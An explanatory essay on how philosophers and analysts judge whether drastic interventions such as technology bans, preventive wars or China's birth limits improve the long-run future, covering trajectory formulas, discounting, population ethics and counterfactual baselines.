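# How to judge whether a drastic intervention leaves the long-run future better

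## What it means to judge a drastic intervention

A drastic intervention is a deliberate action large enough to change the course of a whole society or of humanity, and hard to undo. Examples include a fifty-year worldwide ban on a dangerous technology, a preventive war, and a programme that forces a population to grow more slowly. People who propose such actions often claim that they will make the world better for centuries, or permanently. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts have developed ways to examine these claims, partly by adapting the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to roads and regulations.

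Whether a fifty-year ban on a technology leaves humanity better off depends on how much the technology would have harmed and helped people during those fifty years without the ban. It also depends on whether the ban would hold, or whether some state would continue in secret and end up as the only one with the technology. Other considerations are what the researchers would do instead, and whether the world would handle the technology more wisely after the ban lapses or just face the same danger later. For the long-run future, it also matters whether anybody a thousand years from now would live differently because of the ban. Nobody can answer all of these questions, so the judgement has to be an estimate.

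### The basic terms

A trajectory is the way the world, or its value, unfolds over time under a given choice. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most about present actions is their expected effect on humanity's course over millions of years and longer. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the idea a mathematical form. He writes v(t) for instantaneous value, meaning how good the world is at time t, and draws it as a curve. The area under the curve is V, the total value of the future. If an action changes the curve to v\*(t), its effect is the difference between the two areas:

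V\* − V = ∫ v\*(t) dt (from 0 to τ\*) − ∫ v(t) dt (from 0 to τ)

Here τ is the time at which humanity ends if the action isn't taken, and τ\* is the time at which it ends if the action is taken. The ban might lower the curve for fifty years, because people go without the technology's benefits, and raise it afterwards, because they then use the technology more safely. The ban then improves the future if the later gain in area is bigger than the earlier loss.

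The lower-case v in the formula is the baseline, the trajectory expected without the intervention. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising proposals, calls the baseline "business as usual" and includes in it changes that people would make anyway. Suppose that universities and insurers were already about to abandon the dangerous technology. Much of the safety that supporters credit to the ban would then have come without it, which the Treasury calls deadweight. *The Green Book* also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look better than it is.

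An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the ban gives up benefits worth 50 units whatever happens, and has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster that would destroy 1,000 units of value. Its expected value is 0.10 × 1,000 − 50, or +50. If the chance is only 4%, the expected value is −10, and the verdict reverses. Few experts on a new technology could say with confidence which probability was closer to the truth.

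People face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes or the model that links actions to them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how to weigh the outcomes against each other. The ban would probably involve all of these disagreements. One expert thinks that prohibition stops research, and another thinks that it drives research into hiding. They are using different models, so pooling their probabilities will not settle the matter until they resolve that difference. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such problems, points out that deep uncertainty often concerns decisions that people make over time, while the system responds to their earlier decisions.

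The last term is existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-run potential. Examples include a pandemic that killed everyone and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recovered. Ord would still apply the term if the future kept up to about a tenth of its value. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity later recovered. Many arguments for drastic interventions rest on the claim that the interventions make an existential catastrophe less likely.

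### How the task differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments have a standard method for comparing a proposal with its baseline. In a social cost-benefit analysis, the analyst estimates each option's costs and benefits to society, in money where possible, gives less weight to those that come later, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The method works fairly well for a road bypass, but it has three problems when applied to the fifty-year ban.

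Most of the value at stake may lie beyond any forecast. Ord notes that a typical species in humanity's position could look forward to about 10,000 more centuries. If the average future century is worth as much as the present one, a flawless forecast of the next hundred years covers one ten-thousandth of the total value. If the average century is ten times better, it covers a hundred-thousandth. Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar figure in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assume a 1% chance that civilisation lasts the billion years or so for which the Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people in each century. That makes 10 million centuries, or 100,000 after multiplying by the 1%, and an expected 10¹⁵ future people. An action's effects after the first century would outweigh its effects within it if the average difference it made per century were more than a hundred-thousandth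 as large. That difference is small, but it has to last for the whole period, and whether anything people do now has effects that last so long is disputed.

Ordinary appraisal leaves out nearly all of this, for reasons that are sensible in their own setting. The Treasury's default time horizon is 60 years for infrastructure and 10 for regulations. A ban is a regulation, so by default the analysis would cover only the first 10 years of a 50-year ban. Officials can agree a longer period with the Treasury for proposals with significant effects beyond 60 years. The analysis covers residents of the United Kingdom and excludes potential residents. It also discounts later costs and benefits, which means giving them less weight. At the standard rates of February 2026, set out in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a benefit that arrives in year 50, when the ban ends, counts for 0.1973 of its size,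 or about a fifth.

To see how much this matters, suppose the ban makes the world one unit worse in each of its fifty years, then one unit better in every year from year 51 onwards, for ever. Without discounting, the gains offset the losses by the end of year 100, and everything after that is a net gain. The table gives the totals under the Treasury's rates, assuming the last published rate continues indefinitely.

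| Discounting | Loss, years 1–50 | Gain, year 51 onwards | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | grows without limit | ban |
| Standard rate (3.5%, falling to 2.5%) | 24 | 7 | no ban |
| Standard rate without pure time preference | 26 | 12 | no ban |
| Rate for health and life (1.5%, falling to about 1.1%) | 35 | 44 | ban |

Pure time preference, the preference for having good things sooner, accounts for only half a percentage point of the 3.5%. For horizons beyond fifty years, the Treasury prescribes a test that leaves it out, and here that doesn't change the verdict. The largest component, two points, reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer and so will get less out of an extra pound. The Treasury drops that component for health, since an extra year of life is worth no less to a rich person, and at the resulting rate the ban comes out ahead. The verdict therefore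 depends on whether we treat the units as money or as something more like years of life. Ord rejects pure time preference altogether. He also leaves out the wealth effect, because he is adding up value itself, not money.

The remaining percentage point of the 3.5% is the Treasury's fixed annual allowance for catastrophic risk. A fixed allowance is reasonable for a bypass, which doesn't affect the risk, but the purpose of the ban may be to change it. Ord prefers to describe such risks explicitly, as probabilities that can vary over time and with people's choices, and it is hard to see how else to treat them when judging drastic interventions.

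That leads to the second difficulty, which is that the action changes the system the analyst is trying to forecast. Someone who appraises a bypass can take population, prices and technology from an official projection and hold them fixed, because the bypass is too small to affect them. Similarly, the Treasury tells officials to leave national output out of the comparison because most proposals are too small to change it noticeably. A worldwide ban would change a great deal. It would need inspectors with the right to enter laboratories in every country, and that inspectorate might outlive the ban and be put to other uses. Talented people would go into other fields. Governments that had once agreed to stop a technology might find it easier to stop the next one, or might resolve never to sign such a treaty again. Each of these changes would alter the projection the analyst started from.

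The British manual defines transformational change as radical, permanent and qualitative, typically involving tipping points and effects that reinforce themselves. Officials who expect their proposal to cause such change must explain their assumptions and support them with evidence, which is good advice but does not give them a method for judging the change. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a commentary from the British actuarial profession on a review of the Treasury's discount rate, takes up how governments should assess policies that could transform society, so the question is evidently still open among practitioners. Ord's mathematics does not settle it either, because he works out the effects of small changes to the trajectory, which let one imagine everything else staying roughly the same, and leaves large changes for later study. A fifty-year delay is small compared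 with a million years, but a ban that altered how states govern science could change the shape of the trajectory much more than the delay would.

The third difficulty is that there is only one history, and so no control group. Researchers can find out whether a speed limit saves lives by comparing regions that adopted it with regions that did not. Appraisals made in advance also rely on comparisons. The Treasury, for example, tells officials to correct their cost estimates based on how far off past forecasts for similar projects were. A worldwide ban leaves no region outside it to compare, and there is no set of earlier fifty-year worldwide bans from which to calculate an average error. The problem remains after the events are over because, as the Mercatus Center observes of regulations in general, one cannot know what a rule did without comparing what followed with what would probably have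 followed otherwise.

Historical cases can sometimes serve as a partial substitute. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, which is decent evidence that no single group of early farmers was indispensable to it. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have come sooner or later. The industrial revolution happened only once, and scholars still argue about whether it would ever have come if it had not started the way it did.

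### Better in fact, better in expectation, and permissible

People who argue about a drastic intervention often confuse three questions: whether the outcome was in fact better than the baseline, whether the action was better in expectation given what was known at the time, and whether anyone was entitled to take it.

The ban with a 10% chance of preventing a disaster shows that a good decision can have a bad outcome. Its expected value was +50, but in nine cases out of ten there was no disaster for it to prevent, and the world just lost 50 units of benefit. Critics who then called the ban a mistake would be right about the outcome, but that wouldn't show that the decision was bad. A reckless action can also turn out well, and its success is poor evidence that anyone should try it again.

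Expected value depends on the beliefs a decision-maker ought to have, not the ones they happen to have. Greaves and MacAskill tie the "ought" that guides action to these beliefs, so a government that never looked at the evidence cannot justify the ban by saying it believed the ban would do good. They acknowledge that a minority of philosophers, including G. E. Moore, recognise only an objective "ought", which depends on the facts whether or not anyone could have known them. Other philosophers worry that, for choices like these, nobody may have adequate reason to think either option better overall, a condition they call cluelessness.

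Hindsight gives only limited help with the question of fact. After the ban ends, historians can observe part of the trajectory with the ban, but they can only conjecture about the baseline, and most of both trajectories still lies in the future. Claims that an upheaval "was worth it in the end" are therefore also estimates, with somewhat better data about one of the two trajectories.

Whether an intervention is permissible is a separate question from whether it makes the future better. Forced sterilisation might raise the total value of the future by some calculations, but no government may do it to people. Ord says that his framework covers only value, not personal freedoms or rules that one must never break. The British Treasury lists legal requirements and ethical standards among the constraints that can rule out an option before officials calculate its costs and benefits in detail.

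Greaves and MacAskill argue that on any plausible moral theory, including theories that recognise duties besides producing good results, the stakes in the far future largely determine what one ought to do. But their main example is a philanthropist deciding how to spend $10,000, and she can spend it well without wronging anybody. Their argument is weakest for interventions such as a preventive war, which kills people who have not consented to the risk, or a forced change in population growth, which overrides some of the most personal decisions people make. The methods described below answer only the first two questions, about actual and expected value. A high score on them does not justify setting aside rights and prohibitions, which may still rule the action out.

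To judge a drastic intervention, one first chooses a measure of value and then works out what would have happened without the intervention. Next, one estimates how long the difference will last, using evidence from past upheavals, and combines these pieces into a single estimate. For the technology ban, that estimate will depend partly on how humanity's history ends, as Ord has pointed out. One then tests how reliable the estimate is and makes some allowance for unforeseen consequences. If the answer is still unclear, as it often is, one needs a way to choose without a clear answer.

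## Deciding what makes one future better than another

To compare two trajectories, we first have to decide what the height of the curve measures. Under classical utilitarianism, the height v(t) is all the happiness in the world at time t minus all the suffering. Ord leaves the choice open, so his curve can also include knowledge, art or the environment, and it can be lower when wellbeing is unequal. Some results hold for any of these measures because they depend only on the curve's shape and length, but others reverse when the measure changes, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

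### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four simple ways an action might change the future. An advancement makes people reach every later stage of progress δt years sooner. A speed-up compresses the future in time by a factor γₜ, so a society that becomes permanently 1% faster achieves in 100 years what would have taken it 101. A gain adds the same amount of value, δv, at every moment, as saving a species might if the species has value in itself. An enhancement multiplies the value at every moment by a factor γᵥ, as a lasting improvement in health or in people's values might. The opposites are delays, slow-downs, losses and diminutions.

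The value of each change depends only on the value of the world now, v(0), its value at the end, v(τ), the average in between, v̄, and the duration, τ. The last two columns of the table apply Ord's formulas to an invented future in which value rises from 1 unit a year today to 10 units a year at the end, with an average of 6.

| Change | New curve | Effect on total value | If τ is 10,000 years | If τ is 100,000 years |
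|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year, end date fixed | v(t + δt) | (v(τ) − v(0)) δt | +9 | +9 |
| Advancement of 1 year, end comes sooner too | v(t + δt) | −v(0) δt | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end date fixed | v(γₜ t) | (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/γₜ) τ | +396 | +3,960 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner too | v(γₜ t) | −v̄ (1 − 1/γₜ) τ | −594 | −5,941 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | v(t) + δv | δv τ | +100 | +1,000 |
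| Enhancement of 1% | γᵥ v(t) | (γᵥ − 1) v̄ τ | +600 | +6,000 |

If the future were ten times as long, speed-ups, gains and enhancements would be ten times as important, while advancements would be as important as before. If the final and average values were ten times greater instead, the enhancement would be worth ten times as much and the advancement with a fixed end date eleven times as much, but the gain would be worth the same. So someone who claims that a revolution will make the world permanently 1% better should explain what the 1% is a percentage of. In the shorter future, adding 1% of today's value every year comes to 100 units, while adding 1% of each year's own value comes to 600. Both figures assume that the improvement lasts to the end and that nobody would have made it later anyway, and most real improvements fail at least one of those conditions.

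### Whether it is good to hasten progress

Whether an advancement makes the future better or worse depends on what eventually ends humanity. If science, wealth, institutions and morals all moved ahead by one year at once, people would skip a year at the present level of value and lose about v(0). If something outside human control sets the end date, they also gain a year at the final level, v(τ), so the net effect is v(τ) − v(0) for each year of advancement. But if progress itself leads to the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so no extra year replaces the skipped one and the effect is −v(0).

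Both kinds of ending are plausible. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord lists the burning out of the sun, supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts as endings whose timing doesn't depend on human progress. Nuclear war, resource exhaustion and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence would probably come earlier if progress did. He does not try to settle which kind is more likely. Historians have good evidence that progress has improved people's lives, but that evidence doesn't bear on whether progress also shortens humanity's future.

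If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected value of a year's advancement is p × v(τ) − v(0). If final years are ten times as good as present ones, the advancement is worth having whenever p is above 10%, a threshold that Ord regards as a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In the invented future, the advancement is worth +4 units at p = 50% and −0.5 at p = 5%. If getting a year ahead also means that people never live through the dangers of the skipped year, the better odds of survival might outweigh the loss, even if all the later dangers arrive sooner.

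The signs are reversed for a delay, which is why someone might favour postponing a technology they expect to be beneficial.

Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe is usually worth far more than an advancement. In Ord's example, an intervention raises humanity's chance of surviving near-term dangers from 80% to 81%. If a catastrophe would leave almost nothing of value, this raises the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as an enhancement of 1.25% would. In the 10,000-year future, such an enhancement is worth 750 units, compared with 9 for a one-year advancement with a fixed end date. For a million-year future, Ord estimates that a one-year advancement is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since moving all of civilisation ahead by a year might take as much work as everyone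 alive does in a year.

The value of survival also depends on how good the surviving future would be. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk then adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible adds 80% × 90%, or 72%. MacAskill is less sure that anyone knows how to bring about the larger improvement, so he claims only that the two aims deserve roughly similar priority.

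The 10% is partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous version of today's world would be nearly as good as possible might say 90% instead. Removing the risk would then add 18%, while improving the surviving futures would add only 8%.

### What the formulas assume

Ord's method works only if value can be added up, at least roughly, and if each part of it belongs to a particular time. Anyone who thinks that liberty and happiness have no common measure will reject the first condition. The second rules out some theories about population, such as the view that one history is better than another if the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is higher. A century of people at wellbeing 6 raises that average if everybody else is at 5 and lowers it if everybody else is at 7, so the century's contribution depends on the rest of history. Ord's method can accommodate a similar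 view that takes the average wellbeing at each moment and adds up those averages over time.

He also leaves out pure time preference, so a unit of value counts the same whenever it occurs. Even at a constant rate of half a percentage point a year, the Treasury's figure, one death today would count as much as about 147 deaths a thousand years from now. Ord objects on moral grounds that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live. He also cites experimental evidence that people choosing for others, including future generations, are roughly indifferent to when the benefits arrive.

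Some economists reply that discounting is unavoidable because the total value of an endless future can be infinite, which makes it impossible to compare the options. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that end. He concedes that it can return when the end date is uncertain, since the expected value may be infinite even if every possible future is finite.

Without a discount, a mistake about the year 3000 can decide the verdict, and forecasts that far ahead are mostly guesswork. Heavy discounting would make such a mistake almost irrelevant, but Ord accepts the risk because he wants to study distant effects. Discounting would also change the argument about progress. A sufficiently impatient society could favour an advancement that brings humanity's end closer, because the improvements come soon and the loss falls on people in the distant future. Ord finds this a troubling basis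 for supporting progress, and it is not the one its supporters usually give.

### From small changes to drastic ones

The formulas hold only for marginal changes. For example, the formula for an advancement values each skipped year at today's level, which is accurate enough for one year. But if value grows by 2% a year, fifty skipped years contain about 85 times the present annual value, while the formula gives 50 times.

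A more serious difficulty is that a drastic intervention usually changes the shape of the baseline curve. Ord's general formula, v\*(t) = γᵥ v(γₜ t + δt) + δv, combines all four changes, but it can only slide and stretch the original curve. Suppose that without a preventive war the world would produce 1 unit of value a year for 1,000 years. With the war, it produces 0.4 units a year during fifty years of fighting and recovery, then 1.1 units a year under a more orderly peace. But other states also learn from the war to strike first, and humanity lasts only 800 years after the recovery. The total is 1,000 units without the war and 900 with it. If the peace is worth 1.25 units a year instead of 1.1, the total with the war is 1,020, and the verdict reverses. None of the six rows in the table describes a war that lowers the curve, then raises it, and also cuts it short.

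In an online discussion of his chapter, Ord said that he prefers to draw a trajectory for each option and compare them directly, instead of assuming a default and subtracting it from every alternative. This seems clearly right for drastic interventions, because the trajectory for not intervening then has to be defended with evidence like the others. In the same discussion, MacAskill gave examples of shifts far larger than the one-year shifts in Ord's chapter. He thought that a collapse to pre-industrial technology could delay progress by thousands of years, and he also mentioned deliberately waiting a thousand years before settling space.

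### Totals, averages and people who do not yet exist

Suppose one policy leads to a world of 10 billion people at wellbeing 8, and another to a world of 20 billion people at wellbeing 5. The total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and the average view ranks them by wellbeing per person. On the critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold.

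| View | 10 billion people at 8 | 20 billion people at 5 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (billions of units) | 80 | 100 | larger |
| Average | 8 | 5 | smaller |
| Critical level of 1 (billions of units) | 70 | 80 | larger |
| Critical level of 3 (billions of units) | 50 | 40 | smaller |

With a critical level of 2, the two worlds tie at 60. A government that forced its population onto the smaller path would raise the average and lower the total. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether this was an improvement, because people can agree on every number in the forecast and still disagree about which world is better.

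The ranking also depends on whose wellbeing counts. Ord's curve tracks the value of humanity, but he told a questioner in the same discussion that he wants animals to count in moral choices. A smaller population would probably keep fewer farm animals, which is a further reason to prefer it for anyone who thinks most of those animals have bad lives. If the suffering in a future outweighs the good, extending that future makes things worse. Another participant pointed out, and MacAskill agreed, that raising the average value of the future is always an improvement, but extending its duration is an improvement only if the future is good.

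All of these views are impersonal, meaning that they count the lives of people who may come to exist. On a person-affecting view, a future is better only if it is better for particular people. In the version used here, those are the people now alive. The fifty-year ban in the earlier example causes a loss of one unit a year while it lasts and a gain of one unit a year ever after, so it makes the future better on an impersonal view without discounting. But if people now alive fall steadily from 100% of the population to zero over a century, and everyone shares equally in the losses and gains, they bear 37.5 units of loss and receive only 12.5 units of gain. On this person-affecting view, the ban therefore does not make the future better.

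The two views can also disagree about progress that brings humanity's end closer. On the impersonal view, if progress brings the end a year closer, a year of value is lost. But people alive now lose nothing from this if the end still comes long after they have died, and they enjoy better conditions in the meantime. Ord says his argument holds on any view that ranks a future as worse when both its total and its average wellbeing are lower. He accepts that for anyone who rejects that ranking, the value of progress depends on population ethics.

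Preventing extinction is good on both views. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would save, on average, about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, and that alone would justify large sacrifices. An impersonal view also counts everyone who would live later. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10¹⁵ future people, so the same percentage point would add another 10 trillion lives on average, more than 100,000 times as many. People who agree about the size of a risk can therefore disagree enormously about how much to give up to reduce it.

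The person-affecting view is hard to accept without qualification. It implies that a government that buried a poison today, knowing it would kill people in two hundred years, would not make the future worse, because none of the victims is alive yet. The view is still attractive because it does not require living people to suffer so that additional people can exist, and many arguments for drastic interventions require something similar.

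### When the intervention changes what people value

Some interventions change the people who will later judge them. If a state closed every religious school, the pupils' grandchildren might well be glad that it did. Supporters could then cite this approval as proof that the policy was right.

The division of Germany is good evidence that a regime can change what people want. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated division and reunification as a natural experiment. After reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and the difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes about a third of the difference to the East having become poorer, so that its people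 stood to gain from redistribution. Changed preferences probably explain much of the rest. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected attitudes to converge within one to two generations, but Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found a gap 27 years after reunification. Convergence had slowed, and parents seemed to have passed their preferences on to children born since.

People can want the state to do more without thinking that communism was worthwhile. When people who grew up under a regime later say that its social policies were right, their approval is hard to use as evidence because the regime is partly responsible for it. They might have said the opposite if they had grown up on the other side of the border.

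Such approval can be entirely reasonable and still be weak evidence that things turned out better. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who considers having a child now. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, but if she waits, she will be glad of that instead. Harman thinks the girl's life would go much better if she waited, and the gladness she can predict after having the child is no evidence against this.

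Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of having done something is usually a good reason to believe one should do it, as when a writer expects to be glad tomorrow of having worked on a paper tonight. It isn't a good reason if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. Nor is it one if the gladness would come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. After an upheaval that remade a society, most people would owe their families and convictions to it, so I'll-be-glad reasoning would nearly always fail for one of the last two reasons.

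Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, is more sceptical and thinks that predicted gladness is never enough by itself. The main example is an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and who blessed his father for it on French television. The clown's gratitude may be an adaptive preference, which forms unconsciously because a person has lost other options. Howard proposes predicting the person's attitude under each option and asking whether that attitude would be reasonable. The boy would also have been glad if his legs had been left unbroken, and nobody could explain that gladness as an adaptation to having fewer choices.

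Harman and Howard discuss individuals, but one can apply the same test to a society. If people would be glad that the religious schools had closed, but would be just as glad that they had stayed open if that had happened instead, their approval does not favour either policy. Their approval is more informative if they would be glad of one choice and regret the other. Even then, Harman leaves open whether some experiences could make people reasonably regret the better choice.

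We could instead judge both futures by the values people hold today, but earlier upheavals shaped those values too, and some of the values may be mistaken. MacAskill suggests that people who believe in objective moral facts can judge by the correct moral view, and that everyone else can use the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Nobody knows in detail what either standard would recommend. In his exchange with Ord, MacAskill imagined a society whose leaders want to satisfy preferences, when promoting pleasure would in fact produce more value. Those leaders would have no wish to change course. Ord replied that he might count permanent control by such people as an existential catastrophe.

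MacAskill thinks that committing to one vision of the ideal future now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Plausibly, such a society would have very low existential risk, allow many moral outlooks to flourish, and make major decisions after careful reflection. By this standard, a government that argues for new values and leaves its critics free to answer does better than one that silences them, even if both end up with the same level of approval. A government that is certain it already has the right values will not accept this standard, because it will see its critics' freedom mainly as a chance for people to go wrong.

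## Working out what would have happened otherwise

Only one of the two trajectories ever happens, so evaluators have to construct the other, which is easy to do badly. After decades of research, specialists' estimates of the effect of China's limits on births still differ by hundreds of millions of people.

### Four possible baselines

Suppose the technology covered by the fifty-year ban now kills 1,000 people a year in accidents. The ban would prevent all such deaths, but it would also stop medical uses that would save 30,000 people over the fifty years. Whether the ban saves lives on balance depends on how many people the accidents would have killed without it. The table gives four answers.

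| Baseline | Accident deaths over 50 years | Net effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Present state frozen: 1,000 deaths every year | 50,000 | 20,000 lives saved |
| Past trend continued: 100 more deaths each year than the year before | 177,500 | 147,500 lives saved |
| Forecast that includes how others would act: insurers and engineers halve the yearly deaths over ten years | 27,250 | 2,750 lives lost |
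| Best available alternative: a licensing scheme that allows the medical uses, with 200 deaths a year | 10,000 | 20,000 lives lost |

Assuming that present conditions will continue is reasonable over short periods, or for things that hardly change. It can also serve as a warning of what would happen if nobody reacted. But it is nearly always wrong as a prediction for fifty years, because people react when a technology kills a thousand of them a year.

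Extending a trend works when its causes will keep operating and the forecast period is short compared with the record. Five years of rising deaths are therefore a weak basis for predicting deaths in year fifty.

Measuring what difference the ban makes requires a forecast that includes what everyone else would do without it. This baseline is the hardest to construct because the analyst has to predict how insurers, engineers, voters and foreign governments would act, and so many judgments leave plenty of room to reach the answer the analyst wanted.

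The right comparison for deciding what to do is with the best alternative action. A ban could save many lives compared with doing nothing and still be a poor choice if licensing would save nearly as many and cost less. The alternative has to be one the government could carry out, since any real policy looks bad next to an ideal scheme that nobody would enforce.

### How many births did China's one-child policy prevent?

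In the early 1970s, China's government began a national campaign to limit births. Under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials told people to marry later, leave longer gaps between births, and have at most two children in cities or three in the countryside. Around 1980 the government lowered the limit to one child. A few years later it began to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. It lifted the last one-child restrictions in 2015. Officials say the programme prevented 400 million births.

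Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, traced this figure to an internal study that the national birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The analysts drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, when the rate fell from 37.0 to 33.4 births per 1,000 people, and extended it to 1998, where it reached 28.43. They then compared the line with the actual birth rate in each year after 1970 and added up the missing births, which came to 338 million.

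*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes how Chinese officials changed their claim about prevented births. In 2006, when scholars were pressing China's family planning commission to phase out the one-child policy, the commission's minister announced that birth control had prevented 400 million births by the end of 2005. He said this total excluded births that economic development would have prevented anyway. By 2009 officials were counting from 1980 instead of 1970, which gave the one-child policy all the credit.

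The official baseline assumes that a trend would have continued, but China's birth rate had no real trend to continue. It fell from 34.0 per 1,000 in 1957 to 18.2 in 1961, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, then rose to 43.4 in 1963, so a straight line fits those years poorly.

Assuming that present conditions would have continued gives an even larger estimate of the effect. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, cites a 1991 calculation that 400 million births had already been averted by 1990, assuming fertility would otherwise have stayed at its 1970 level of 5.8 children per woman. The same kind of assumption also helped bring about the one-child policy. Politicians supported the policy with projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist, who assumed that women would keep having three children each for a hundred years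 and projected that China's population would reach 4.3 billion in 2080.

Whyte and his co-authors replaced the straight line with birth rates from other countries. They found 16 countries with birth rates between 30 and 38 per 1,000 in 1970 and at least a million people, including Brazil, Thailand, South Korea and Venezuela. None had a mandatory birth control programme. Their average birth rate fell from 35.55 in 1970 to 21.96 in 1998, so the official line was 29% too high by then. They also noted that fertility in China had dropped from nearly six children per woman to 2.7 or 2.8 before the one-child policy began, and they expected China's rapid economic growth to have pushed birth rates down even faster than in the 16 countries. They called the claim of 400 million "entirely bogus", but they did not calculate how many births their own baseline implied.

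Goodkind did that calculation by projecting China's 1970 population of 814 million, sorted by age and sex, forward with the fertility of other countries. By 2015, China had 360 million fewer people than it would have had with Vietnam's fertility, 520 million fewer than with that of the 16 countries, and 940 million fewer than with India's. He thought the Indian figure was probably too high because India had lower levels of education. The 16-country baseline, which critics of the official figure had chosen, therefore seemed to support that figure. Wang and colleagues answered that his numbers for 2005, the date of the official claim, were 257 million with Vietnam and 381 million with the 16 countries, both below the official 400 million. They also said that they had picked the 16 countries to show how crude the official method was, and had never meant to suggest that those countries resembled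 China.

Much of the argument since then has been about which country's path China would have followed. Goodkind prefers Vietnam, which shares China's Confucian heritage, single-party rule and market reforms. But Vietnam introduced its own two-child policy in the late 1980s, so the comparison measures the effect of China's stricter limits relative to milder ones. Wang and colleagues point out that China's income per head was more than three times Vietnam's by 2015, and that from the mid-1980s its fertility tracked that of Thailand, which never forced anyone to have fewer children. Goodkind replies, in effect, that China was too poor for the comparison with Thailand to hold. When China's fertility first fell to 1.5 children per woman, its income per head was $2,880, less than a third of Thailand's at the same fertility level. He adds that China's growth resulted partly from having fewer children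 to support. If that is right, choosing comparison countries by their later income builds some of the policy's effects into the baseline.

Researchers disagree most about the effect of the one-child policy by itself. Goodkind credited the campaign of the 1970s with the 73 million children missing by 1980 and with their missing descendants, about 120 million people by 2015. He attributed the remaining 400 million to the one-child era. This assumes that without the one-child limit, fertility would have returned to the path of the 16 countries. Wang and colleagues calculated from his inputs that fertility would have had to jump from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, which they called absurd. They also rejected "no birth control" as the baseline, because the government would hardly have given up birth control altogether if it had not adopted the one-child policy.

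Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to choose comparison countries without relying on the analyst's judgment. They used the synthetic control method, which finds the weighted average of other countries that most closely matches the country under study before a policy begins. They matched on fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy, the age at which women have children and the sex ratio among small children. The weighted average's fertility after the policy starts is the estimate of what China's fertility would have been without it. To judge whether the gap between China's actual fertility and this estimate could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure as if other countries had adopted the policy and checked whether China's gap stood out.

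They made this comparison twice. For the policy of the 1970s, which they date from 1973, the blend was 37% India, 21% Jordan and 15% Thailand, with smaller shares for other countries. By this comparison, the policy had reduced China's population by about 85 million by the end of the decade. For the one-child policy, they matched a new blend to China from 1973 to 1979, so that the baseline was a China that kept the earlier limits. This blend was 75% South Korea and 16% Thailand. The comparison showed no statistically significant effect. If anything, China had about 70 million more people in 2015 than the blend implied.

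Goodkind's *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019) criticizes both the blends and the question. Missing data had forced the researchers to drop 123 countries, which had an average fertility of 4.71, compared with 3.60 in the countries they kept. Three-quarters of the baseline for the one-child policy came from South Korea, which had one of the fastest-growing economies and steepest fertility declines in the world. The weights were also unstable, since a further test for the years after 1991 replaced South Korea with a blend that was 68% Greece. Goodkind also noticed that an appendix extended the first blend, the one without any birth limits, beyond 1979. Judging by eye from the graph, he estimated that this baseline implied a reduction of 700 million or more in today's population. The one-child baseline implies instead that China has 70 million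 more people than it would have had without that policy. It measures only what the one-child limit added to the earlier limits, while the extended baseline measures the effect of all the limits together.

| Source | Baseline | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study | Trend of 1950–1970 continued | Straight line through birth rates, extended to 1998 | 338 million births prevented by 1998, later raised to 400 million |
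| Whyte and colleagues | Path of 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 | Average birth rate compared with the official line | Official line 29% too high in 1998; no total of their own |
| Goodkind | Path of Vietnam, the 16 countries or India | Population projection with their fertility | 360, 520 or 940 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, policy of 1973 | No new limits in the 1970s | Weighted blend, mostly India, Jordan and Thailand | 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s |
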